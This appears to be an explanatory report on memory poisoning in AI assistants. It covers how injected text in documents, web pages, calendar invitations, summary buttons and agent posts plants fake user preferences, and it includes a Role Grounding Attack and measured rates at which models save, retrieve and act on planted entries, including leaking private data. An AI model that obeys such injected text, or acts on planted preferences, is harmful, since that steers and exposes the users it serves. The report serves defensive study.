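# Fake user preferences in the memory of AI assistants, and how they override real choices

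## How AI assistants store and use a person's preferences

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Copilot (Microsoft) are among the best known. The model itself keeps nothing between conversations. It works from its context, the text the program gives it each time, and a new conversation starts with a new context. The companies therefore add *assistant memory*, which is text about a user that the program keeps between conversations and gives to the model as context.

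Microsoft says that memory lets an assistant personalise its responses and also holds the working knowledge it needs to carry out long tasks coherently. This report is about personalisation, and specifically the *preference statement*, a sentence about what a user likes, wants or allows that an assistant keeps for later use. Most preference statements presumably come from something the user said or did. But other people can get text saved too, and the assistant may then treat a preference the user never had as the user's own.

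### Saving the sentence

Suppose a user asking for help with a dinner menu mentions that she is vegetarian. Google and OpenAI intend their assistants to remember this kind of preference. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes "Always give me vegetarian recipes" among its examples, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences alongside names and favourite colours.

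Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper on the security of these systems, write the process down as three functions. The user's input U consists of a question q and any document d that comes with it. A writing function W looks at the input and at the existing memory M and produces new entries, so that the memory becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later conversation, with a new input U′, a retrieval function R picks entries out of memory and the model G generates the answer y:

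y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

W receives the whole input, including any attached document, not just what the user typed. The formula also simplifies what the products do. It only adds entries, while Microsoft says Copilot also merges related memories and updates outdated ones.

There are two common ways to build W. In one, the model has a memory tool, which is a function of the surrounding program that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The request amounts to "save: the user is vegetarian", and the program carries it out during the conversation. The user may have asked for this ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), or the model may make the call unprompted. Pulipaka and colleagues place ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group.

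In the other approach, the answering model replies as usual, and a separate program called a memory manager reads the exchange and extracts whatever looks worth keeping. Mem0, a memory system that Pulipaka and colleagues use as their example, works this way. It runs asynchronously, so "the user is vegetarian" may enter the store long after the dinner menu is finished.

A commercial product can use both designs. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat instead of summarising conversations after they end. Some Enterprise plans still use the older design, in which the system refreshes a summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT has both an explicit list of saved memories and a newer, continually updated summary.

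Either design loses some of what the user said. A user may say "I'm vegetarian, more or less, at least until the wedding", which the system stores as a short sentence in the third person. If that sentence omits the qualifications, no later step can recover them unless the system also consults the original chat.

### Fetching it again

A week later, the user opens a new conversation and asks what she could cook in half an hour. Her question doesn't include the word "vegetarian", so the system has to retrieve it from memory.

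The simplest method is to include everything stored in the context of every conversation. Claude's older memory works roughly this way. Anthropic describes a summary that provides context for each new standalone conversation. This method cannot miss the user's diet, provided the summary includes it, but it also gives the model the diet when the user wants help with a spreadsheet. The stored text also has to stay short because the context has limited room.

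Larger stores call for a search. The usual one works by similarity of meaning. A separate model, an embedding model, turns each stored sentence m into a list of numbers e(m), a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program does the same with the question q and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(m, q) = e(m) · e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(q)‖).

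A value near 1 means the two texts are closely related, and a value near 0 means they are hardly related. The program ranks the stored sentences by this number and passes the top few to the model. "The user is vegetarian" should score well against a question about cooking even though the two share almost no words. It may score poorly against "plan my sister's birthday", where the diet matters just as much. Similarity only approximates relevance, so the program can miss relevant sentences and pass on irrelevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues note that many assistants with memory retrieve stored sentences this way. Claude searches past chats with a related method. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, the general term for looking up text and adding it to the context before the model answers.

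A third possibility is to give a model the stored items, or a list of them, and ask which ones are relevant to the question. That can catch the birthday case, but it adds a step, and no formula explains the model's choices. The companies publish little about which products do this. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* comes closest, saying that ChatGPT decides "which available information is relevant to a response" and looks for context only when this is likely to improve the answer. That could describe either selection by a model or a similarity search.

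### Answering in its light

The model's context now contains the company's instructions, the remembered sentence and the new question, and the model generates a reply based on all three. It suggests a lentil curry and no chicken, although the user has not mentioned her diet in this conversation.

The stored sentence makes some continuations of the text more likely and others less so, but no program removes the meat dishes from a list. The result depends on how the model interprets the sentence. It might treat "vegetarian" as a firm rule for the user's own dinner and set it aside when she is catering for an office party, or it might apply it to the party too. Both readings are defensible, which is one reason stored sentences are both useful and hard to control.

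Memory can also affect what an assistant searches for before it answers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better web search query, such as a user's location and dietary preferences in a search for restaurants. If a steakhouse does not come up in the results, the assistant cannot recommend it from them, and the user sees only the places that did come up. When an assistant can send messages, handle files or make purchases, a remembered preference can shape its actions as well as its replies.

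### What the four products keep, and what users can do about it

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions written by the user. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying FAQ describe a memory summary, "Instructions for Gemini" (called "Saved info" in some regions) and personalised insights that Google generates from past chats. Eligible subscribers can add a feature called Personal Intelligence, which Google says lets Gemini also use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data. Claude keeps a set of topics such as the user's role, projects, people and working style. Copilot for workplaces keeps saved memories, inferences from chat history and custom instructions, according to Microsoft (2026).

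Microsoft's descriptions of how Copilot saves memories are not entirely consistent. According to its February 2026 overview, Copilot automatically saves key information from chats. According to its page on managing Copilot memory, Copilot asks the user whether to save something that seems important, and shows a "Memory updated" notice when the user has told it to remember something. These descriptions leave it unclear whether Copilot can save a memory without telling the user.

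The companies also treat sensitive information differently. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics, but users can allow it to. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. A vegetarian diet is harder to classify, since the reason for it may be health, religion or neither. Google says Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats when its memory is on. Microsoft says its consumer Copilot remembers names, interests and goals but no demographic or other sensitive data.

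All four assistants let users see what is stored, though some show it more completely than others. Claude lists its topics in the memory settings, where users can read, edit or delete each one. Copilot lists saved memories with a delete button beside each. ChatGPT and Gemini show summaries that users can correct, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary omits some details, and that the "Sources" ChatGPT may show under an answer do not cover every factor behind it. Gemini can label an answer "Your saved info", but Google says the label occasionally appears by mistake. Users therefore have a decent chance, but no guarantee, of finding out which stored preference shaped an answer.

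Deleting a stored preference takes more care than viewing it. In ChatGPT, deleting the chat in which a user mentioned her diet does not necessarily delete the memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. Memories are also separate from chats in Claude's current memory and in workplace Copilot's saved memories. If Gemini has information from a connected app, Google asks users to delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. OpenAI's option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to the information but does not delete it from its source.

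Switching memory off has no single meaning either:

| Control | What switching it off does | What stays | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Reference chat history" | Stops the use of past chats; schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories | OpenAI |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence for one chat | Stops personalisation of that chat from past chats, instructions and connected apps | The stored information; the chat can still inform later ones | Google |
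| Claude, "Pause memory" | Stops both the use of memory and new saving | All existing memory | Anthropic |
| Claude, "Reset memory" | Deletes all memory permanently, including that of projects | The chats | Anthropic |
| Copilot consumer app, "Saved memories" | Stops new saving | Saved memories, until the user deletes them | Microsoft |
| Workplace Copilot, "Saved memories" | Stops Copilot from applying saved memories | The saved memories | Microsoft |
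| Workplace Copilot, "Chat history" | Deletes details drawn from chat history after 30 days | The saved memories | Microsoft |

The consumer Copilot entry describes the app that Microsoft updated in August 2026. For an earlier version, Microsoft says that turning off personalisation and memory makes Copilot forget its memories of the user's conversations. Someone used to that version could reasonably believe that turning memory off in the updated app deletes a stored sentence, when it only stops Copilot from using it. All the companies offer a temporary or incognito chat for conversations that should stay out of memory.

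### Settings, defaults and opt-outs

The switches in the table are *settings*, which are choices recorded in a product's controls rather than as remembered sentences. A *default* is what the system does when the user has chosen nothing. An *opt-out* is a user's recorded refusal of something the system would otherwise do. For the consumer Copilot app, Microsoft lists separate switches for memory, web search, sharing data with Bing, Edge and MSN, and personalised advertising, which may draw on chat history and saved memories. A user who turns off the last of these has opted out of personalised advertising.

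Memory is often on by default. This is true of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and of saving in workplace Copilot. Google also turned on learning from past chats by default when it introduced the feature, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. An assistant can therefore store a lot about a person who has never opened the memory controls.

Program code can enforce a setting, whereas a remembered sentence takes effect only if the model follows it. Microsoft explains that when an administrator turns off the control that governs memory in workplace Copilot, employees see their own memory switches in the off position and cannot turn them on. The code checks a stored value, and the wording of a chat or document cannot change the result. Similarly, if a user turns web search off and the program enforces the switch, it withholds the search function from the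 model. The stored sentence "the user does not want web searches" leaves the function available and relies on the model not to use it each time, even when the question seems to call for a search or another sentence in the context favours one.

Microsoft makes the same distinction in its design principles for memory. It says deterministic systems, meaning ordinary code that gives the same result every time, should control access to memory. "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary," the company writes. Microsoft is concerned there with information leaking between users, agents and organisations, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that has to hold without exception.

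Sentences are still useful for preferences too specific for a switch. No developer will build a switch for "vegetarian, except at my mother's", but a language model handles that phrase rather well. A control's location also doesn't determine whether it is a switch or a sentence. Custom instructions are in the settings menu, yet they are free text that the model interprets. Claude's switch for sensitive topics is either on or off, but something still has to judge whether a given remark about food concerns health.

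### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, through the same channel. Products mark which parts come from the user and which from a web page or file, and developers train models to respect the marks, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails. In a *prompt injection*, the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Researchers call the injection indirect when the text comes from outside content such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which indirect prompt injection led to leaked data and unsafe use of tools. If the assistant has no memory, the effect typically ends with the conversation. If it has memory, the effect can continue into later conversations, because the injected text can instruct the assistant to save a sentence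 about its user.

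## What makes a stored preference fake

Suppose an assistant reads a web page containing an injected instruction of this kind and saves the sentence "The user prefers to buy groceries from Fernley's." Fernley's is a made-up shop, and our vegetarian user has never heard of it. When she next asks where to order lentils, the assistant's memory already contains what looks like her own preference.

A *fake preference* is a statement in an assistant's memory that attributes a preference to the user, when the user neither expressed nor holds that preference and someone else caused it to be stored. Planting one is a form of *memory poisoning*, which means getting an assistant to save false or hostile content. Microsoft describes memory poisoning as an outsider injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" that the assistant then treats as "legitimate user preferences". That description covers more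 than preference statements, so a fake preference is the narrower idea. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists memory poisoning.

A user has "expressed" a preference if she said or did something that conveys it, as our user did when she mentioned her diet while planning a menu. She doesn't have to have asked the assistant to remember it. If only a request counted, nearly everything ChatGPT remembers would fail the test. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories that 80 people had donated for research, and detected no request to save anything in 96% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates. Most memories pass under the broader definition, since Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memories they studied to be directly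 grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT.

A stored preference isn't fake if the user holds it but has never voiced it, as when an assistant correctly guesses that someone likes short answers.

"Someone else" has to mean a person or organisation, other than the user, that set out to get the sentence saved. The company's software writes every entry in the memory, so if ordinary saving counted as someone else's act, the condition would exclude nothing. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which users plant innocent-looking background about themselves, such as a fictional project, so that the assistant will later answer a harmful request. This is a misuse of memory, but it doesn't meet the condition because the false statement is the user's own.

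### Neighbouring problems

A fake preference may begin with a prompt injection, but the preference itself is the sentence left in memory afterwards. That sentence can affect later conversations in which the model reads nothing hostile. An injection that makes an assistant recommend Fernley's once and leaves nothing in memory does not create a fake preference.

A false fact about the world can persist in the same way. If "Fernley's is the cheapest grocer in town" is stored in memory, the assistant might send the user to the same shop for months. But the assistant can discover that this claim is wrong by comparing prices, whereas only the user can correct "The user prefers Fernley's". The assistant also has a good reason to follow her preference even when another shop is cheaper. Many real entries are hard to classify as either fact or preference. For example, a note that some company is a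 "trusted source" is worded as a fact about the company, but it has the effect of a standing preference about whom to cite.

An attacker who poisons training data alters some of the text a developer uses to train a model. The effect ends up in the model's parameters, where it can reach everyone who uses the model. A fake preference is stored as readable text in one user's memory, so it reaches fewer people, and the user can find and delete it.

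Even without an attacker, a preference that was true when stored can later mislead an assistant, because people change their minds and old entries remain in memory. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured this with facts that change over time, such as the hour of a regular meeting. When the memory had no rule for retiring old values, 70.3% of the prompts it produced contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. When each new value replaced the previous one, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. The researchers had deliberately revised 80% of the facts, so the 70.3% figure is higher than ordinary use would give.

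A preference can also be current but wrong for the task. Zhang and colleagues found that everyday traits in memory, such as impatience, changed how assistants set tool parameters in unrelated and sometimes safety-critical work. The traits were all true of the user, yet the average failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. *HabitusMem* (2026) likewise distinguishes between whether a preference is valid and whether it applies to the present situation.

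### Hard cases

Our user pastes a long article into the chat without reading it and asks for a summary. One line in the article says how much she likes Fernley's. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) includes test cases like this one. An attacker plants a claim in an outside document, the user later pastes a passage from it, and the system labels the text as coming from the user because she sent it. These cases were one of three families of attack in the benchmark, and they accounted for 50.7% of the attacks that got past the paper's own defence.

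A stored preference is fake if it comes from a line in an article that the user pasted for a summary, because pasting an article doesn't express agreement with it. It would be different if the user had read the line, agreed with it and left it in. The assistant receives the same text in both cases, and a user who only skimmed the article falls somewhere between them.

Microsoft found companies using buttons that promise a summary of a page but also send the assistant a request to remember the company. When a user clicks one, the request reaches the assistant as if she had typed it. Microsoft points out that hovering over the button shows the full address, including the hidden request, so a careful user could catch it. Even so, the saved preference is fake, because she clicked to get a summary and the company wrote the request to remember it. If the button were openly labelled "Remember us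 as a trusted source", she would be expressing the preference that the assistant saves.

A stored preference can be a wrong inference that no one intended. For example, a user asks for a steak recipe for her father's birthday, and the assistant wrongly concludes that she eats meat and stores this, though she never said so. Some of the 16% of memories that Dash and colleagues did not find directly grounded may be errors of this kind.

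A stored preference can also be fake because the assistant attributes someone else's preference to the user. In one test in *HabitusMem*, a user who already likes jasmine tea buys some more as a gift for a sister who loves it. Both memory writers in the test handled this well, and all ten memories from the gift version recorded a present for the sister. If they had recorded the sister's taste as a new fact about the user, that would also have been an error that no outsider caused.

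A user can come to share a preference that was planted. Suppose a shop called Fernley's tricks an assistant into storing "The user prefers Fernley's" in its memory. The assistant keeps suggesting the shop, and after three months she really does like shopping there. By the definition, the entry is no longer fake, because she now holds the preference. One could object that this rewards the trick, since the planted entry helped produce the liking that made it true. The objection has force against what the shop did, which is still memory poisoning, but it is a weaker reason to call the entry fake. If she deleted the entry and the assistant asked her where she likes to shop, she would give the same answer.

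An attacker might also plant a sentence that is true from the start, by correctly guessing what the user prefers. That preference isn't fake either, though the user could fairly object to a stranger writing in the assistant's memory of her.

### The Role Grounding Attack

The hardest case involves *agents*, which are assistants that can carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. Some agents now read and write posts on platforms made for agents. An agent might learn from a post which weather service works well and save that lesson.

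*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this sharing can go wrong. One agent publishes a post about a tool and quotes its own user saying they prefer it. The quotation is accurate and the post names its publisher. A second agent reads the post, and its memory system saves something like "the user prefers this tool", wrongly attributing the preference to the second agent's own user. The paper calls deliberately exploiting this mistake a *Role Grounding Attack*.

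The mistake turns on the word "user", which names a role and not a particular person. Bu and colleagues write ω(a) for the person whom agent a serves, and ρ for the rule that matches a role word to a person. In an ordinary chat with agent a,

ρ(user) = ω(a).

The word "user" should refer to a different person, ω(a*), when it appears in a conversation quoted from another agent, a*. People routinely make this adjustment. If a friend reads out a letter that says "I can't stand coriander", they attribute the dislike to the letter's writer, not the friend. The attack works when the memory system keeps the preference and the word "user" but loses the record that they were quoted. The system then applies the ordinary rule and assigns the preference to ω(a).

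Memory systems were already weak at keeping track of who said what. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on simulated group conversations, where a correct answer can depend on who said something and who is asking. Yang and colleagues observe that systems designed for one-to-one chats use a user's ID to separate people's stores, but not to interpret what a statement means. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, against 43.2% for a plain keyword search. The questions were deliberately hard, since the test kept only those that a baseline program had failed.

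Bu and colleagues ran their attack on a simulated platform with five memory systems (A-MEM, LangMem, Mem0, Hindsight and MemOS) and six models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6 families. In each combination, the agent first read posts, including the attacker's, and then handled 500 simulated requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers or weather. They repeated each experiment 15 times. For each request, the agent chose among ten similar tools, so the attacker's tool would be chosen about 10% of the time by chance. Each post kept a label naming the agent that posted it while the memory system processed it.

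They measured two outcomes. Steering succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's tool. Leaking succeeded only if the agent chose that tool and also handed it a piece of private data, such as an email address or the key to a paid software service. For the leak, the post planted a further preference, for higher-accuracy results, and the attacker described the tool so that supplying the data seemed to be the way to get them. The researchers compared the attack with three others, and these are the averages over all 30 combinations:

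| Attack | Steered the tool choice | Leaked private data |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated tool names and descriptions | 59.48% | 7.02% |
| Advertising text that praises one tool and runs down its rivals | 74.04% | 8.25% |
| Content disguised as a user instruction or trusted document (the method of Pulipaka and colleagues) | 68.95% | 47.63% |
| Role Grounding Attack | 92.37% | 69.57% |

The results varied by model and memory system. On GPT-5.6-Terra, plain advertising steered the choice more often than the Role Grounding Attack with all five memory systems, and on GPT-5.6-Luna it did so with four of the five. When several attacks competed for the same agent, the Role Grounding Attack won 78.41% of choices on average, but on Terra advertising beat it with two of the four memory systems tested. An attacker who only wants to steer the choice may therefore not need a fake preference.

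Advertising was far worse than the Role Grounding Attack at extracting data. It extracted nothing from either GPT-5.6 model, while the attack succeeded in 18% to 66% of attempts on those two models and 68% to 97% on the other four. This is probably because praise for a tool gives an agent a reason to choose it but not to hand over its user's email address. A stored preference for accuracy, combined with the attacker's description of the tool, does give the agent a reason to hand over the address.

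To find where the mistake happens, Bu and colleagues traced 125 attack posts through three of the memory systems. Most of the resulting entries named the system's own user and left out the attacker: 75.7% in A-MEM, 78.1% in Mem0 and 99.0% in Hindsight. They then asked each system, as it wrote an entry, to mark whether "user" meant its own user or someone else. Mem0 marked its own user for 92.4% of entries, and A-MEM and Hindsight did so for all of them. The systems had therefore misread the posts, not just summarized them carelessly. When an entry kept the right owner, agents picked the attacker's tool in only about 9% of cases, which is no better than chance. This is strong evidence that naming the wrong owner is what leads agents to pick the attacker's tool.

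A model can keep track of who wrote the text it reads. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a small model different priorities for choosing a delivery service. When one copy directly read the other's internal record of its text, it gave the partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers. It never did so when the partner's thoughts arrived as a signed text message. Xu's models could read the whole message as they answered, whereas the agents in the attack worked from entries that a memory system had already condensed.

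Bu and colleagues also tried reminding the memory system, before each save, who had published the post and that "user" inside it meant someone else. Steering fell from 94.32% to 32.36% on average. It dropped to about chance level with A-MEM and LangMem but stayed above 50% with Mem0 and MemOS. This was a single run with one model and 110 requests, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the main results. None of the experiments tested a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

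### Is it fake if nobody made it up?

Bu and colleagues stress that nothing in the post is fabricated, and they call the result a *misattribution*. There is a case for not calling it fake. The first user has the preference, the post reports it correctly, and the publisher signs it. The only false statement comes from the memory system. The word "fake" also suggests a lie in the incoming text, and a defender who looks for one will miss the attack. Bu and colleagues had a model review posts for malicious content, and in all five subject areas it passed the Role Grounding posts and flagged posts like those of Pulipaka and colleagues.

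The preference can be called fake because the word describes the stored sentence, not the post. "The user prefers this tool" is false of the user whose memory holds it, even if it was true of someone else. The claim that nothing is fabricated also has limits. In the experiments the researchers filled in a template, and an actual attacker could just as easily invent the quoted user, since the agent reading the post can't check that such a person exists. In the version that leaks data, the tool's description gives a misleading reason for requesting the data.

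The second answer fits the definition better, provided that someone wrote the post so that it would be misfiled. The memory then attributes the preference to a user who neither expressed nor holds it, and the attacker caused this. If an agent published the same post without that intent, the reader's memory would contain the same false sentence, but it would be an error, not a fake. Nobody could tell the two apart by reading the entry. Even an accurate record of its source would show only which agent published the post, and both the attacker and the innocent publisher post under their own names.

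## How a planted sentence comes to change later answers

A fake preference has no effect while it sits in memory. The planted sentence about Fernley's changes our user's later answers only if the program puts it back into the model's context and the model lets it shape the reply. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore break an attack into three conditions: the assistant saves the sentence, fetches it in a later conversation, and acts on it. All three have to hold, so the chance that an attack succeeds is a product:

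P(success) = P(saved) × P(fetched | saved) × P(acted on | saved and fetched).

The vertical bar means "given that". The three factors are the *injection rate*, the *retrieval rate* and the *usage rate*. They are easy to misread because each is a share of a different total. An attack can have a usage rate of 80% and still hardly ever work, if the assistant rarely saves the sentence.

The attacker in this model controls only some text that the assistant will read. He cannot read the user's memory or write to it directly, he doesn't know what she will ask later, and he takes no part in the later conversation.

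### How the text reaches the assistant

The delivery routes differ mainly in what the user has to do. A link that pre-fills a prompt, like the summary buttons Microsoft found, takes one click. A shared document, an email or a code repository requires the user to ask the assistant to read it. A web page may require even less, since the assistant can find it while searching for an answer. An agent that reads social posts can pick up the text while its user is doing something else, as in the Role Grounding Attack. Products can mark text from all of these routes as outside material, except for the pre-filled prompt.

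Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated several of these routes before anyone had measured them. In May 2024 he reported to OpenAI that text in a connected document, an image or a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report, treating this as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then planted a memory that made ChatGPT's macOS app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server he controlled in every new conversation. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but outside text could still make ChatGPT save memories.

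In February 2025 he did something similar to Gemini. When a user asked for a summary of a document, hidden instructions in it made Gemini save a false memory after the user later gave an ordinary reply, such as "yes". Google rated the risk as low, arguing that the attacker first had to trick someone into summarising a hostile document and that Gemini's memory had limited influence on a session.

Later that year, Nassi, Cohen and Yair weakened the first half of that argument in *Invitation Is All You Need*. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, which anyone who knows a user's email address can usually send her. Gemini read the invitations when the user asked about her schedule. One of the attacks they demonstrated poisoned Gemini's memory. Google added defences after they reported the problem.

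These demonstrations proved that the attack was possible. They gave no idea of how often it works.

### How often assistants save the sentence

Pulipaka and colleagues measured this in May 2026 with 700 pairs of a document and a goal, which is the sentence the attacker wants in memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents, emails and code, and each came with a realistic user request about it. In 500 pairs the goal was meant to influence conversation ("behaviour goals"), and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does with files, messages or commands ("action goals").

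Of the 500 behaviour goals, 211 promote a brand or disparage a competitor, 196 give the user a political belief, and 93 invent a personal fact such as a debt or an illness, so not all of them are fake preferences. On every model, the commercial goals were slightly easier to plant than the invented personal facts.

The researchers used the same attack template for every goal. They used a language model, Kimi-K2.5, to generate templates and review why they failed against a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They then tested 30 candidates on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose the best one. None of these four models is among the six in the results below, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an earlier version of one of them.

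The experiment covered both saving designs, the memory tool and the memory manager. In this experiment, the manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the attack had to get the false claim into the reply before the manager could save it. An attempt counted as successful only if another language model judged that the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

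| Model | Behaviour goals, memory tool | Behaviour goals, memory manager | Action goals, memory tool | Action goals, memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

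These are the rates without any added defence. One rate for DeepSeek is uncertain because it is 96.2% in the table but 82.2% in the discussion in the paper's appendix.

The manager design does better because two models have to fail instead of one, but how much better depends on which model is the manager. When the researchers gave the same conversations to five small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the planted claim in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The table's manager columns use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a product with a stricter manager could have much lower rates.

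The wording of the attack also mattered. In a smaller test on 30 examples, attacks with an explicit request to save something succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Attacks that only implied the request succeeded 8.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 3.3% on Kimi. A web page that merely praises Fernley's is therefore unlikely to plant a preference this way. The Role Grounding Attack needs no such request, but in that attack the memory systems processed the attacker's posts directly.

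GPT-5.5's 99.8% looks like a fact about the model, and it is only partly that. The researchers had rebuilt each company's setup as closely as they could, including the company's instructions, the memory tool and the way an uploaded document appears in the context. For some of this they relied on leaked prompts. They then ran three of the models in one another's setups, on 100 examples split evenly between behaviour and action goals:

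| Model | In the ChatGPT-style setup | In the Claude-style setup | In the Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost everything in its own ChatGPT-style setup but almost nothing in the other two. One plausible reason is that the ChatGPT-style setup gives the model a document as raw text with no visible wrapper, while the Claude-style setup encloses it in tags and the Gemini-style one in a structured record. But switching setups changed everything at once, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Models also differed within the same setup. In the ChatGPT-style one, Sonnet saved 98% of the behaviour goals but only 56% of the action goals, while GPT-5.5 saved 100% and 94%. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training may account for Sonnet's resistance to action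 goals.

The models also differ in how often they refuse openly. In the behaviour tests with a memory tool, Sonnet openly refused in 41.9% of the cases where it saved nothing, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. Gemini did so in 4.1% of such cases, and mostly carried on with the task in the rest. If the assistant ignores an attack without mentioning it, the user is safe for the moment but doesn't learn that the document is suspicious.

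### How often the sentence comes back

For the later stages, the researchers opened a new conversation without the document, so the attack could only work through memory. They paired 200 of the goals with related questions and another 200 with unrelated ones. For the Fernley's goal, a related question would be "Where can I order lentils?" and an unrelated one would be about a spreadsheet.

The researchers asked each model directly to remember the goals, then used the sentences it wrote. If a model refused, they used the sentence a more compliant model had written. They did not use the entries saved during the attack because Sonnet had saved so few action goals that there would have been almost nothing to test.

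In the main test, a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, selected the memories relevant to the user's question. With behaviour goals, it fetched the planted sentence for 90% to 95% of related questions and only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. With action goals, it did so for 94% to 98% of related tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

Similarity search gave comparable results for behaviour goals when it returned the top five from a store of 40 to 60 memories. When it returned the top 15, it also retrieved the planted sentence for 34% to 44% of unrelated questions, because it always returns 15 memories, even if fewer are relevant. For action goals, it retrieved the planted sentence at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. Requests to an agent tend to resemble one another ("finalise the report and send it"), and the planted action goals resemble them too. A product that puts every memory in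 the context has a retrieval rate of 100%.

An attacker can also word the sentence so that it comes back more often. If q₁, …, qₙ are questions the user might plausibly ask, the best wording is

m* = argmax over m′ in C(m) of (1/n) × [sim(m′, q₁) + … + sim(m′, qₙ)],

where sim is the cosine similarity from the first section and C(m) is the set of paraphrases of m that keep its meaning. The researchers had a language model propose up to 100 paraphrases of each goal, and another checked that the meaning had not changed. The winning versions often read less like a tidy fact and more like notes towards a task, with several near-synonyms. For a grocer, the sentence might mention deliveries, prices and weekly shopping as well as the shop's name. The attacker needs no access to the user's memory for this, just a decent guess about what people ask.

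### How often the model acts on it

Once the planted sentence was in the context, a judge model labelled the conversation or the agent's log according to whether the sentence had influenced the outcome. The labels matched those of human annotators in 97.5% of the action cases. Agreement was lower but still substantial in the behaviour cases, which are more subtle.

| Model | Behaviour goals, related question | Behaviour goals, unrelated question | Action goals, related task | Action goals, unrelated task |
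|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

The paper's best-known figure, 60% to 89%, is the share of cases in which an agent acted on a sentence already in its context, counting only action goals and related tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the same numbers as retrieval rates in their introduction and as a share of successful injections in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Only the preprint's abstract, which has "among successful retrievals", matches the measurements, though it omits the restriction to related tasks. With unrelated tasks included, the usage rate for action goals was between 33% and 53%.

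The models rank differently on saving false memories than on acting on them. The two GPT models saved nearly every behaviour goal but were the least likely to use one, while Sonnet saved fewer and used them more readily than either. A company that reports only how well its assistant resists saving false memories leaves out how readily the assistant acts on the ones it does save.

Relevance makes such a difference because an effective planted sentence looks like helpful background. If our user asks where to order lentils, a good assistant would take into account a shop she supposedly likes, so recommending Fernley's can look like good service. Pulipaka and colleagues call this *contextual assimilation*. It may also explain why product promotion was the most effective kind of behaviour goal. Averaged over the six models and over related and unrelated questions, the models used 41.5% of the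 sentences promoting a product, compared with 28.0% of those that gave the user a political belief. They used 40.0% of invented personal facts, since they tended to treat a false illness or debt as a constraint they had to respect.

### From three rates to one

Multiplying the stages gives a rough figure for the whole attack. For GPT-5.5 with a memory tool, behaviour goals and related questions,

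0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

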